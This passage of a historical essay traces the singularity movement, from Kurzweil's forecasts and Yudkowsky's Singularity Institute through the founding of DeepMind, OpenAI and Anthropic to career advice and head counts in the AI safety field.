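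The comparison with the Rapture fits Kurzweil's version of the singularity better than Yudkowsky's. Under Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism, believers and unbelievers share the same fate, so nobody is left behind. In Kurzweil's version, the people who understand what is coming and look after themselves will live to see it, while most of their generation will die just before it arrives.

The technology writer George Gilder described Kurzweil's outlook as a substitute religion for people who had lost their traditional faith. Kurzweil conceded that there were at least apparent similarities, but said that he had not been looking for a new faith. He had started studying trends in technology to time his inventions, and had thought about life and death only later. But according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has also said that his father's death in 1970 was what first interested him in what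 technology might make possible. The two accounts may both be true, since he could have studied trends for business reasons and cared about the results because he missed his father.

Kurzweil hopes to live until the singularity, which is a reason to check his forecasts for wishful thinking. If hope were distorting his judgment, he should do worse on the subjects that matter most to him personally. He was right about chess and drones and wrong about his own rejuvenation, which fits that pattern. But medicine may be harder to forecast than computing, and a handful of predictions is too few to distinguish the two explanations.

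The resemblance and the need do not show that the singularity will not happen, since people who long for a cure are sometimes right that one is coming. Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, accepts the resemblance, but in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (2014) he treats Kurzweil's popularity as a sign that religion is evolving rather than dying out. The physician who reviewed the 250 pills did so for an association of Mormon transhumanists, whose interest in Kurzweil was presumably not a substitute for belief in God.

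Critics who try to show that the belief is unjustified have to discuss evidence. Bringsjord (2011) argues that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, who hold a belief on faith without good reasons for it. He writes that even in religion, believers as serious as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking. Bess argues that nobody could ever confirm or refute Kurzweil's vision. That is true of the claim that the universe has a purpose and that humanity exists to fulfil it, but Kurzweil's dated predictions can be checked. Anyone could check in 2024 whether he had become biologically 40 again, and in 2029 people will be able to check his forecast for AI.

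Kurzweil replies that his predictions come from decades of data on computing power, and that his critics expect linear progress when the data show exponential growth. This answers the charge that he has no evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the growth will continue, or whether faster computers will lead to a mind, a cure for ageing and a universe that wakes up. The data support each of these three outcomes less than the one before.

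Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, took the comparison literally. In 2015 he founded a church called Way of the Future to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The church was tax-exempt, and Levandowski led it without pay. Its teaching centred on the singularity and presented worship of a superintelligent AI as a way for people and machines to live in harmony. Some commentators wondered if the church was a joke or a way to save tax.

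Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its money, about $170,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. The amount had not changed since 2017, so the church seems to have done little in those four years. He reopened it in 2023 and claimed that a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI. Even if he was right, that is a tiny number compared with the readers of Kurzweil's bestsellers, so hardly anyone who was excited by the singularity wanted to attend a church for it.

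Many people now building AI would not call themselves Singularitarians, but they joke that they are "building God". An essay in The Free Press reports that nobody the writer has met means this literally, and that the phrase describes how powerful they expect AI to be once it starts to improve itself. Most of them are lapsed believers or were never religious, and they see the world as atoms and physical laws. The writer rejects the theory that they are using the work to replace lost faith, and argues that absorbing work has always given people meaning and that this work happens to lead to questions about where humans came from and what will follow them.

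These are one observer's impressions, and people are not always aware of the needs their work satisfies. But some of the AI workers in the essay are afraid of what they are making, whereas Kurzweil, waiting with his pills and his father's boxes, expected the singularity to save him.

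## 2003 to 2013: Recruiting, training and paying for the work

In November 2002 the Singularity Institute lost its funding for Yudkowsky's research when Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had founded the institute with him, could no longer afford to support it. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that his fellowship had been worth $24,000 a year and that he had also lived rent-free on the Atkinses' property. Another donor had given enough for four more months. After that, he planned to live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him the mental energy to continue part-time. He would consider that a failure because, he wrote, nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

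Yudkowsky expected little from large foundations because he thought their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to each other. He asked instead for introductions to rich individuals and to small foundations controlled by one or two founders. A doctorate might have made him look more respectable, but in *The nature of academia* he told a correspondent that it was not worth four or eight years. He asked whether he could have those years back if it suddenly became clear in 2008 that the world needed a complete theory of Friendly AI right away. This reasoning made sense only if the singularity might be very close, and his lack of academic standing made it harder to persuade outsiders for years afterwards.

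### The standard for a seed AI programmer

In his 2003 essay "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", Yudkowsky described the colleagues he wanted. He wrote much of it "for the express purpose of scaring people away", and said the people he eventually hired would not need to read the whole page, because they could work out the rest from a hint. He thought there might be a few places for "nongeniuses" who could program reliably, on tasks that did not touch the deep problems of AI, but he expected fierce competition for those places. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but said he would not hold one against a candidate.

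The programmer Jeff Kaufman quoted these passages in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), after a machine learning researcher had told him that the essay was clearly the work of a crank. Kaufman had at first taken it for a parody. He asked whether Yudkowsky would retract the essay, or saw it as a scientist sees an old paper they would now write differently. Yudkowsky skimmed the essay and said it was more like the old paper.

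The essay was official policy, and the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, linked to it as the requirements for joining the AI team (Emerson, 2004). Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, was looking for "Singularitarians" with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Emerson reported that the design for the seed AI was close to completion but that the theory of Friendliness was not, and the institute would not start building until it had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity.

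A high standard is reasonable if one programmer's mistake could kill everyone. But an essay that tries to frighten readers away selects for confidence as well as ability, and people who overestimate themselves are the least likely to be frightened. In December 2009 several LessWrong readers said the essay had left them thinking that the institute had no use for them except as donors. They were commenting on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a recruiting post by Anna Salamon, who worked there. One of them guessed that Yudkowsky took this tone because he constantly met people who thought they could easily solve Friendly AI, while most readers had never met such a person.

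Other readers focused on the programming language. Yudkowsky had written that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough to build the AI, and that they would probably write it in Java. One reader compared this to announcing a time machine and adding that the parts would come from Target. Yudkowsky replied that he had wanted something fast and well tested that was not C++, and that he no longer considered AI a coding problem. He admitted that the essay needed updating, and that Salamon and her colleagues could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

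The institute had very little money to hire anyone. Emerson listed every donor for March and April 2004. One gave $7,000, another gave $1,200, two gave $200 each, and five had promised monthly sums totalling $280, which makes about $9,200 for the two months. The monthly donations, the only ones the institute could count on, would have covered about a tenth of the $32,000 a year that Yudkowsky thought he needed to live as he had before.

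### The Singularity Summits

The institute found a larger audience through the Singularity Summit, a conference it first held at Stanford University in 2006 with the support of Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, became the institute's most important donor. The institute held a Summit every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. The speakers included critics as well as believers and, by the end, famous scientists with no connection to the movement, such as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker.

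Many people came to the Summits to hear about longer lives and faster computers, and the institute used the events to introduce them to the danger of AI. At the 2009 Summit, Salamon summarised the institute's case in four claims: intelligence can transform the world, an intelligence explosion may be sudden, an uncontrolled one would kill us, and a controlled one could save us. One listener was grateful that she left out life extension and other transhumanist interests, which he thought put off people who cared just as much about the problem.

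At the same Summit, Yudkowsky said that he might have become a science fiction writer, but had to remind himself to do what needed doing rather than what was most fun or even what he had a talent for. Thiel wished that everyone working on string theory would turn to AI or ageing, and nobody on the stage disagreed.

The Summit made a slight profit, according to Holden Karnofsky's notes from an interview with the institute's staff (Karnofsky 2011), but it was more useful for the people it attracted. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who founded Skype, told Karnofsky that he considered the Summit valuable (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn had become a donor after spending several days in the Bay Area looking for someone who could refute the institute's arguments and finding nobody.

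### The house in Santa Clara

In 2009 the institute began inviting people to live with it. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* offered a summer in the Bay Area with "some of the best thinkers you'll ever meet". Fifteen LessWrong readers spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, and in December Salamon opened the programme to applicants year-round. The institute paid for the Visiting Fellows' room, board and, if necessary, flights, but gave them no other stipend. By spring 2010, when it published *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, people could stay for between a week and three months.

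Salamon took the opposite approach to Yudkowsky. She had heard that more than one brilliant person had not written to the institute for fear of not being good enough, and told readers that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". She wanted capable people who aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk. Mathematical brilliance was a plus, as were legal training, web design, extraversion and the ability to get mundane jobs done. Emerson had asked for Singularitarians five years earlier, but Salamon did not use the word or require applicants to want a singularity.

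The Fellows' projects were as varied as their skills:

- They wrote about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and other parts of the foundations of AI that the institute considered safe to publish.
- They worked on The Uncertain Future, a website on which visitors enter their own probabilities for future events and see what these imply about AI.
- They drafted academic papers on such questions as how fast an AI might improve itself and how many possible goals would be foreign to human values.
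- They edited the LessWrong wiki and prepared for the next Summit.

A Swedish software developer spent five weeks of his holiday there in 2009, though he had worried that he would not be talented enough. He worked on the Summit's website and some papers, read a lot, played games, and argued about strange forms of decision theory. Another resident recommended the library. A volunteer librarian scanned the books with his webcam and put the catalogue online, including the Wii games. Yudkowsky had no part in running the programme.

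The developer returned that winter to look for a job in the Bay Area, so he could donate some of his pay and take part in more of the institute's projects. Another participant came back as a volunteer to write academic papers. A third left planning to succeed in a field he enjoyed and give away part of his earnings, and was glad to be "in the network". All three told their stories under a recruiting post to encourage new applicants. They are probably not typical, because someone who had wasted a summer had less reason to write about it there.

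Salamon also advised people who were not ready to come. An 18-year-old who had dropped out of school wrote that he was only now realising that people were treating existential risk as a real problem. He had planned on a simple life with a simple job, and asked what he should learn instead. She told him to work on his rationality, study mathematics, physics or programming, practise dealing with people, and exercise. She also warned that people who reason badly about the distant future can do more harm if they act on their conclusions than if they do nothing.

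### Working for the institute or paying for it

The exchange between Yudkowsky and Thiel at the 2009 Summit bothered a LessWrong reader. He asked whether the only legitimate occupations left for an intelligent person were working on the singularity and making as much money as possible on Wall Street to pay for that work. He also asked what place that left for Michelangelo, Beethoven and science fiction.

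Yudkowsky seems to have replied in a video, which the site's members transcribed in *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*. His best-known career advice probably comes from this video. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in a wiki hostile to him, quotes the advice. He said people should find whatever they were best at. If that was inventing new mathematics for AI, they should join the institute, and if it was investment banking, they should work on Wall Street and "transfer as much money as your mind and will permit".

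The advice applies the division of labour. Salamon earned $36,000 a year, so four bankers who each gave $9,000 could pay for one researcher like her, and would do more for Friendly AI than by struggling with the mathematics themselves. The phrase about mind and will also allowed for human weakness, since a donor who burns out after a year gives less than one who keeps some money for a pleasant life. Effective altruists later developed the idea as "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

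Someone speaking for the institute told the reader that, roughly estimated, 20% of Americans could donate over a quarter of their income without serious consequences, but only 1% could identify the very best cause without a lot of luck. Most of that 1% could join the affluent 20% if they worked hard. By this account, hardly anyone could do Friendly AI research, or even recognise the talent for it. A reader replied that this was the wrong picture of a subject that barely existed. He argued that any good mathematician who understood the problem could contribute as well as anyone at that stage, and that nobody could train new researchers until there was some material to teach them.

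The institute's finances suggest that he had a point. In early 2011 its staff gave Karnofsky these approximate figures:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, research | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon, research | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme, at $15,000 a month | $180,000 |
| Everything else | about $94,000 |
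| Total | about $500,000 |

It had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total. The Fellows programme had almost paid for itself through donations, so it was a way of finding donors as well as researchers.

When Karnofsky asked what the institute would do with substantially more money, the staff told him they had no immediate plans for it. They wanted a small surplus in case they met someone worth hiring, and expected that a real project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. For the time being, another banker's donation would mostly have gone into reserve, because the institute was short of people who could do the research and could not get them by spending more.

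### Teaching people to think

Donors had supported Yudkowsky to design a Friendly AI, but he was spending years on teaching. He wrote about human reasoning on Overcoming Bias for more than two years before starting LessWrong in 2009. In early 2011 he was turning these essays, known as the Sequences, into two books on rationality. He told an interviewer that he would then have to spend at least a year studying mathematics, out of "a sense of inadequacy", before he turned to the theory of an AI that modifies itself.

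His own past gave him good reason for this. He was intelligent and dedicated in 1997, when he made proposals that he later believed would have killed everyone, so recruiting more people with those qualities would not prevent the same mistake. Most engineers can learn from their failures, but if the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, nobody may be left to learn. People in this position have to get the answer right by argument, so it is reasonable for them to study how arguments go wrong.

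Salamon argued that anyone who wanted to reduce existential risk had to be able to weigh confusing evidence fairly in spite of strong emotions, and then take the conclusion seriously enough to act on it. Most people lack the second ability, and lacking it protects them when they weigh the evidence badly. A course that taught only the second ability would remove that protection and produce fanatics.

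Commenters on her recruiting post discussed the danger of overconfidence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked on decision theory, said that it made him nervous when his reasoning differed from that of most people. Yudkowsky told him to "make the break, clean snap", saying that Dai was more rational than the vast majority of those he disagreed with and that explaining away their opinions was bad for his mental health. Another commenter, evidently Robin Hanson, asked where he could find the test that compared Dai with the rest of the intellectual world. He wrote that if the world was crazy, Dai very likely was too.

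Yudkowsky's advice has some merit, because a researcher who waits for everybody to agree will never start on an unusual problem. But Hanson's question was central to the whole programme. LessWrong had no such test, so its members could not easily tell whether years of reading about bias had improved their reasoning or only taught them to label other people's mistakes.

The teaching became more organised. In the summer of 2011 the institute replaced the Fellows programme with a ten-week "Rationality Bootcamp". In 2012 Salamon, Julia Galef and others founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate nonprofit that taught techniques for making decisions and changing habits at multi-day workshops. Many participants came to improve their own lives and had no interest in AI, but CFAR remained connected to work on AI safety. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* announced a later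 18-day course, run jointly with the institute, that combined CFAR's techniques with the foundations of AI to prepare people for AI safety research.

Yudkowsky's most popular teaching material was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online from 2010. In it, a scientifically minded Harry investigates magic. *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, part of a 2012 series on what donors could buy, presented the novel as a recruiting tool. The institute wanted young mathematicians and computer scientists because they were better at inventing new mathematics, had not yet settled into careers, and were more open to radical ideas. The last two traits also make people easier to persuade of something false.

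Other people moved to be near the work. After the institute settled in Berkeley, its staff, CFAR's instructors and LessWrong readers rented shared houses in the area, much as the Fellows had lived in Santa Clara. Sharing helped with high rents and the institute's low salaries, and people who had felt alone with their worries could discuss them over dinner. But a resident's employer, friends and housemates might all belong to the same small community, so someone who came to doubt the cause could lose friends and a home as well as a job.

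Most readers of LessWrong never went that far. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed them in 2011 and received 1,090 replies. The median date they gave for the singularity was 2080, 35 years later than Kurzweil's. When he asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, 17.8% chose an engineered pandemic, the most common answer, and 16.5% chose unfriendly AI. Only a few per cent had signed up for cryonics. He did not ask whether they called themselves Singularitarians, but most did not consider AI the greatest danger, and few can have organised their lives around it.

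### A pastor's son becomes executive director

Luke Muehlhauser described how he reorganised his life in his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. He grew up in Minnesota as an evangelical Christian and a pastor's son. In his early twenties he studied the historical Jesus to know him better, but he lost his faith because of what he read. He started a blog about atheism and interviewed philosophers for a podcast. Through LessWrong he came across I. J. Good's description of an intelligence explosion. He could not find a flaw in the argument, and concluded that the outcome would matter more than anything else he might work on.

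Muehlhauser was then working in computer support in Los Angeles. He quit his job, moved to Berkeley, and joined the institute as an intern in April 2011. By November he was its executive director. He recognised that changing his life in this way was unusual, because most people who accept a surprising conclusion go on living as before.

The singularity may have been a substitute for religion for him, since he lost one great cause and soon found another. It is equally possible that he was unusually willing to change his life because of an argument. He had already done so when he gave up a faith he loved, and someone who does that is more likely than others to do it again. The institute gave him, a newcomer, the top job within eight months, which suggests that it had few experienced managers to choose from.

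### Karnofsky's criticism

Holden Karnofsky had left a hedge fund to co-found GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence. By the time GiveWell published *Singularity Summit* (2010), several readers had asked for its opinion of the institute. Karnofsky was interested partly because people around the institute thought so critically about how to do the most good.

In the 2011 interview he accepted many of the institute's most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a friendly one would be enormously beneficial. But he doubted that this particular team could do anything about it. Famous researchers ignored its arguments, and the people he knew who were best placed to judge them disagreed. Impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. If its staff had rare insight, he expected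 to see some results that others had tried and failed to achieve, such as patents, products or important publications.

The staff answered that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky's programming language, Flare, might have been impressive if he had not decided that it was the wrong problem to work on. Patents and products were also risky, because anything generally useful for building AI would help people who did not care about safety. Karnofsky thought they could avoid this risk by working in harmless areas like speech recognition and translation, and that they would benefit from testing their ideas against something other than their own intuitions.

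Karnofsky was right that they needed such a test. The institute had given one up in 2000, along with the plan for an AI industry. But translation was less harmless than he supposed. In 2017 a Google paper on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. On Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10²³ future lives, a donation with one chance in 10¹⁵ of securing them would be worth 100 million lives on average. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for an absurdly large and unlikely reward. Anyone who accepts such reasoning can be persuaded to do almost anything. The institute's staff agreed with him and said they did not use the argument themselves.

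A year later he published his objections at length. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three main criticisms of the institute's view of AI:

- An AI that pursued a "Friendly" goal with all its power would be extremely dangerous even if experts had designed the goal, because they might have made a mistake that nobody noticed.
- The institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on the world, and a tool, which only gives advice. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but does not drive the car. A very intelligent tool might answer humanity's questions without ever pursuing a goal of its own.
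- The institute's scenario required many separate things to be true. If there are five of them, for example, and each has an independent chance of 80%, the chance of all five is only 33%.

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in June. Google Maps can rank routes because its designers know that drivers usually want to arrive soon. A tool that recommends a plan for curing cancer also has to rank plans, and if its ranking leaves out something people care about, the top plan may have a terrible side effect that its users are not clever enough to spot. The designers of a safe tool would therefore have to solve much of the problem of Friendly AI. This reply is strong when plans are too complicated to check, but weak for the many useful questions whose answers people can verify. Karnofsky's proposal also faces a commercial problem, because a company that makes a good adviser can usually earn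 more by letting it act.

Karnofsky and the institute disagreed less over his first criticism than it appeared. Yudkowsky had stopped in 2002 because he feared such a mistake, and the institute's research was an attempt to make one less likely. The criticism still applies to anyone who would run the machine relying on a proof. The institute could reply to his third criticism that its whole scenario didn't need to be probable. A 33% chance of disaster would be more than enough reason to work on the problem, although it would not show that the institute's team could solve it.

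Karnofsky's criticism of the organisation was harder to answer. He wrote that the institute believed, without good grounds, that it was more rational than others, had few ways of finding out when it was wrong, and spent its time on activities that had little to do with its goals. Muehlhauser read a draft and conceded most of this. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways that nobody there had clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky considered this admission significantly in the institute's favour.

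In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser still defended the institute as a good choice for donors who wanted to reduce existential risk. But he had already begun to run it more conventionally, with a strategic plan, a proper record of its donors and regular progress reports. He said he had found much of what the institute lacked in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. This was embarrassing for an organisation that taught rationality, and good evidence for Karnofsky's view that general cleverness had not made its staff competent at running one.

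Muehlhauser was also less certain than his predecessors about the final goal. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* said it was not obvious whether the institute should ever build the AI itself, but argued that assembling trustworthy and highly capable people would be useful either way. The 2004 bulletin had presented building the AI as the institute's central project.

Karnofsky also changed his mind, writing in 2016 that he now took the risk from AI much more seriously and thought better of the people who had warned about it early. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that he then led, gave the institute $500,000 that year and $3.75 million the next, despite strong reservations about its research. The institute had still not produced the kind of achievement he had asked for in 2011. More had changed among well-known AI researchers, who had begun to discuss the risk.

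### Giving up the name

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. As part of the sale, it agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The new name suited the institute's remaining work. CFAR had taken over the training and Singularity University the conference, and Muehlhauser concentrated MIRI's efforts on mathematical research and workshops for mathematicians. Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, did not want to keep the old word either, and on his website he calls "Singularity" obsolete because its meaning has changed.

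## 2010 to 2026: Careers in AI companies and AI safety

Shane Legg was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had never changed his mind. In 2003 he went back to university to study AI, and he called his doctoral thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2008 he argued that Yudkowsky's approach would be too slow. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, whom he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's other problems.

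### DeepMind and its first investor

Legg had several connections with the Singularitarians. He had worked for Goertzel, and together they popularised the term AGI. In 2008 a Canadian affiliate of the Singularity Institute gave his thesis a $10,000 prize. But he disagreed with the institute's strategy of relying on a single, provably safe design. In 2009 he proposed a kind of venture capital firm that would back several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress.

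A year later he was running a team that needed an investor. He and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit. Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the conference and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who donated to the institute, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Hagey's 2025 Wired article, *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with both inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping the company reach Thiel. But Legg's forecast came from Kurzweil, and Hassabis had been interested in AI since he designed computer games as a teenager. Without Yudkowsky, the two men would probably still have met in London and wanted to start a company.

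Without the Summit, DeepMind's founders would have had more trouble funding the company. Most AI researchers in 2010 dismissed predictions like Legg's, and he recalled that many people found talk of AGI "completely bonkers". Thiel was one of the few rich people who already took the subject seriously, partly because he had been funding Yudkowsky's institute for years. The Summit therefore probably allowed DeepMind to start earlier than it otherwise would have, though it is impossible to know when, or whether, another investor would have come forward.

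Legg also led DeepMind's technical safety team and talked to job applicants about the risks of AI to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said these conversations made her worry about her children's future. Legg was far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and in 2023 he gave himself and others a 70% chance of solving the safety problem by 2028. About 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's employees, had joined an internal group he started for those interested in AGI.

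### OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Hagey, conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI. In early 2015 Altman published two blog posts on the dangers of machine intelligence. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (then running MIRI), and Dario Amodei (an AI researcher who later joined OpenAI). Altman and others announced OpenAI that December.

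In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was in a position to know, but he was also teasing a man who by then thought OpenAI was likely to get everyone killed. His statement is good evidence that the founders were thinking about Yudkowsky's writing, but weaker evidence that they would not have acted without it.

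Some readers of LessWrong went to work at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had written on the site since its early years, led research there on making language models do what people want. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Daniel Kokotajlo, another regular writer on the site, joined later to work on forecasting and policy.

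Effective altruists supplied money too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on the board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky shared a house with both and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 the Amodeis and five colleagues, who had come to disagree with OpenAI's leaders about safety, founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first round of investment. Most of the money in the next round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had chosen his career on the advice of effective altruists.

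None of these founders regularly called themselves Singularitarians. Altman titled a 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", but he used the word to mean fast, fairly smooth progress, which is closer to Kurzweil's meaning than to Vinge's. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei complained about people who talk like prophets, as if it were their mission to bring about the world after AGI. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

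The title of Hagey's article overstates the case. The methods that made the companies successful came largely from outside the singularitarian movement. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto showed the power of large neural networks in 2012, and Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. Singularitarians and their heirs affected who started the companies, when they started them, and how much the founders worried about what they were building. Without them, other companies would very likely have used the same methods, perhaps with less worry.

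People can also fund a project without agreeing with its aims. According to recordings described by Gizmodo, Thiel told an audience in September 2025 that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel's funding had once kept going.

### How a vocation became career advice

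Yudkowsky had chosen Friendly AI as the cause and told people to find what they were best at and use it to support that cause, by research or with money. In 2011 the philosopher William MacAskill and the student Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in Oxford to help people choose a cause as well as a way to contribute to it. The name is the number of hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The founders were effective altruists rather than Singularitarians, and at first they gave a lot of attention to global poverty.

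Their method compares problems by multiplying three things:

(good from solving 1% of the problem) × (% solved by 1% more workers) × (% that one person adds to the workforce).

The three terms are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. Their product is the good that one more person can expect to do. An enormous problem can still be a poor choice if nobody can make progress on it or if a hundred thousand people are already trying.

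Suppose that AI safety has 1,100 workers and research on some disease has 100,000. One more person adds 0.09% to the first group and 0.001% to the second. Suppose also that solving 1% of the AI problem would do ten times as much good as solving 1% of the disease problem, but would be ten times harder. Scale and tractability then cancel out, and the newcomer does about 90 times as much good in AI safety, entirely because fewer people work on it.

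Both suppositions are invented, which is the method's main weakness. People can count workers, but nobody has measured what share of the AI problem an extra researcher solves. That figure could be negative if research meant to make AI safe mostly helps companies build it faster. The field also becomes less neglected as more people follow the advice. If the workforce grows from 400 to 1,100, each newcomer adds little more than a third of what they would have added before.

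The last step is to assess personal fit, which means how well someone would do in a particular job. In many fields the best people achieve several times as much as the average, so someone who would be excellent at one job and mediocre at another may do more good in the first, even if it addresses a less important problem.

80,000 Hours became known for promoting earning to give, and Bankman-Fried went to work for a trading firm to earn money to donate. By 2015 the organisation was recommending earning to give as a long-term career for only a small proportion of people. Effective altruism had attracted a few extremely rich donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who fund Open Philanthropy. A couple that rich can give more than thousands of well-paid professionals combined, but they still need other people to do the work they fund.

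Bankman-Fried's fortune briefly seemed to settle the debate over earning to give. In 2022 his Future Fund gave large sums to AI safety and related causes, until his exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The collapse left organisations that had been short of people short of money. The case for earning to give therefore depends on what the field lacks at the time, which people training for a career have to guess a decade ahead.

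In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It considered AGI plausible by 2030 and thought that few people were working on the risks. It would keep its advice on other problems online.

One critic complained that 80,000 Hours used to help people compare causes and now told them the analysis was finished. Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that every organisation has to pick some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is fair for the organisation, which can hardly repeat the whole comparison each year, but it helps newcomers less, because those who go there for advice on what to do with their lives will now mostly hear one answer. The Centre for Effective Altruism chose to keep teaching the general principles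 instead.

### Ruth's choice

Ruth, a hypothetical 28-year-old software engineer, has accepted that AI is the problem to work on. A trading firm has offered her a job that would let her donate $200,000 a year. She could also retrain as a safety researcher at a nonprofit, where each researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads. At first sight the options are equal, because either would add one safety researcher.

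The donation adds a whole researcher only if the nonprofit knows somebody it would like to hire but cannot afford. If Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance of this, her money adds half a researcher on average. How much she would add by taking the research job herself depends on who would get it if she turned it down. If the next candidate would do 80% as much as she would, she adds only a fifth of a researcher, plus whatever the other candidate does instead. If the nonprofit would otherwise leave the post empty, she adds a whole researcher.

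On these figures, she should go to the trading firm if good candidates are waiting for research jobs, and do the research if those jobs stay vacant. Her fit can reverse either answer. If she would be three times as productive as the next candidate, it hardly matters how many others are applying.

Both options may be wrong. According to *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that compiles figures from other sources, the main bottleneck is a training system too focused on producing researchers. If that is right, the field may need people to manage researchers, start organisations and run offices. Ruth has led a team of 12 programmers, and she may be overlooking her most useful skill because research has more prestige.

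The method can't make her certain, but it helps her see what she needs to find out. She can ask several nonprofits whether they are short of money or candidates. She can also try a small research project in her evenings before she gives up her job, so that she loses only a few months if she hates it or is bad at it.

### Who works on AI safety and who pays them

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to *Field Building Analysis*, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. An earlier estimate put the total for 2022 at about 400, but some of the increase is because the later count covered more organisations. *Field Building Analysis* puts annual growth at 21% for technical staff and 30% for the others.

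These totals come from one person's count of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, based mainly on their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten counted. Someone who worked at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The count also leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. The true number might easily be twice as high, but it would still be small compared with the workforce that builds AI.

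MIRI barely appears in the count, which treats its technical programme as closed in 2024 and lists five people in advocacy. By then MIRI was a minor employer in the field it had helped to start, though it had once expected to build the first superintelligence.

Newcomers now have a fairly clear route into the field. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair people with experienced mentors for a first research project. It also lists institutes with long fellowships. MATS began in 2021 and brings its participants to Berkeley or London for about three months. They choose a problem with their mentor, work on it full-time, and present the results. The stronger ones can stay for several more months. SPAR is part-time and remote. Other courses teach the engineering skills the research requires or introduce people to policy.

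Unlike the Visiting Fellows in Santa Clara, MATS participants receive a stipend (about $12,000 for ten weeks in 2025) and a computing budget. *Field Building Analysis* estimates that changing one person's career costs between $5,000 and $40,000, depending on the programme. Of the people who took BlueDot Impact's introductory course in 2022, 37% now work full-time on AI safety.

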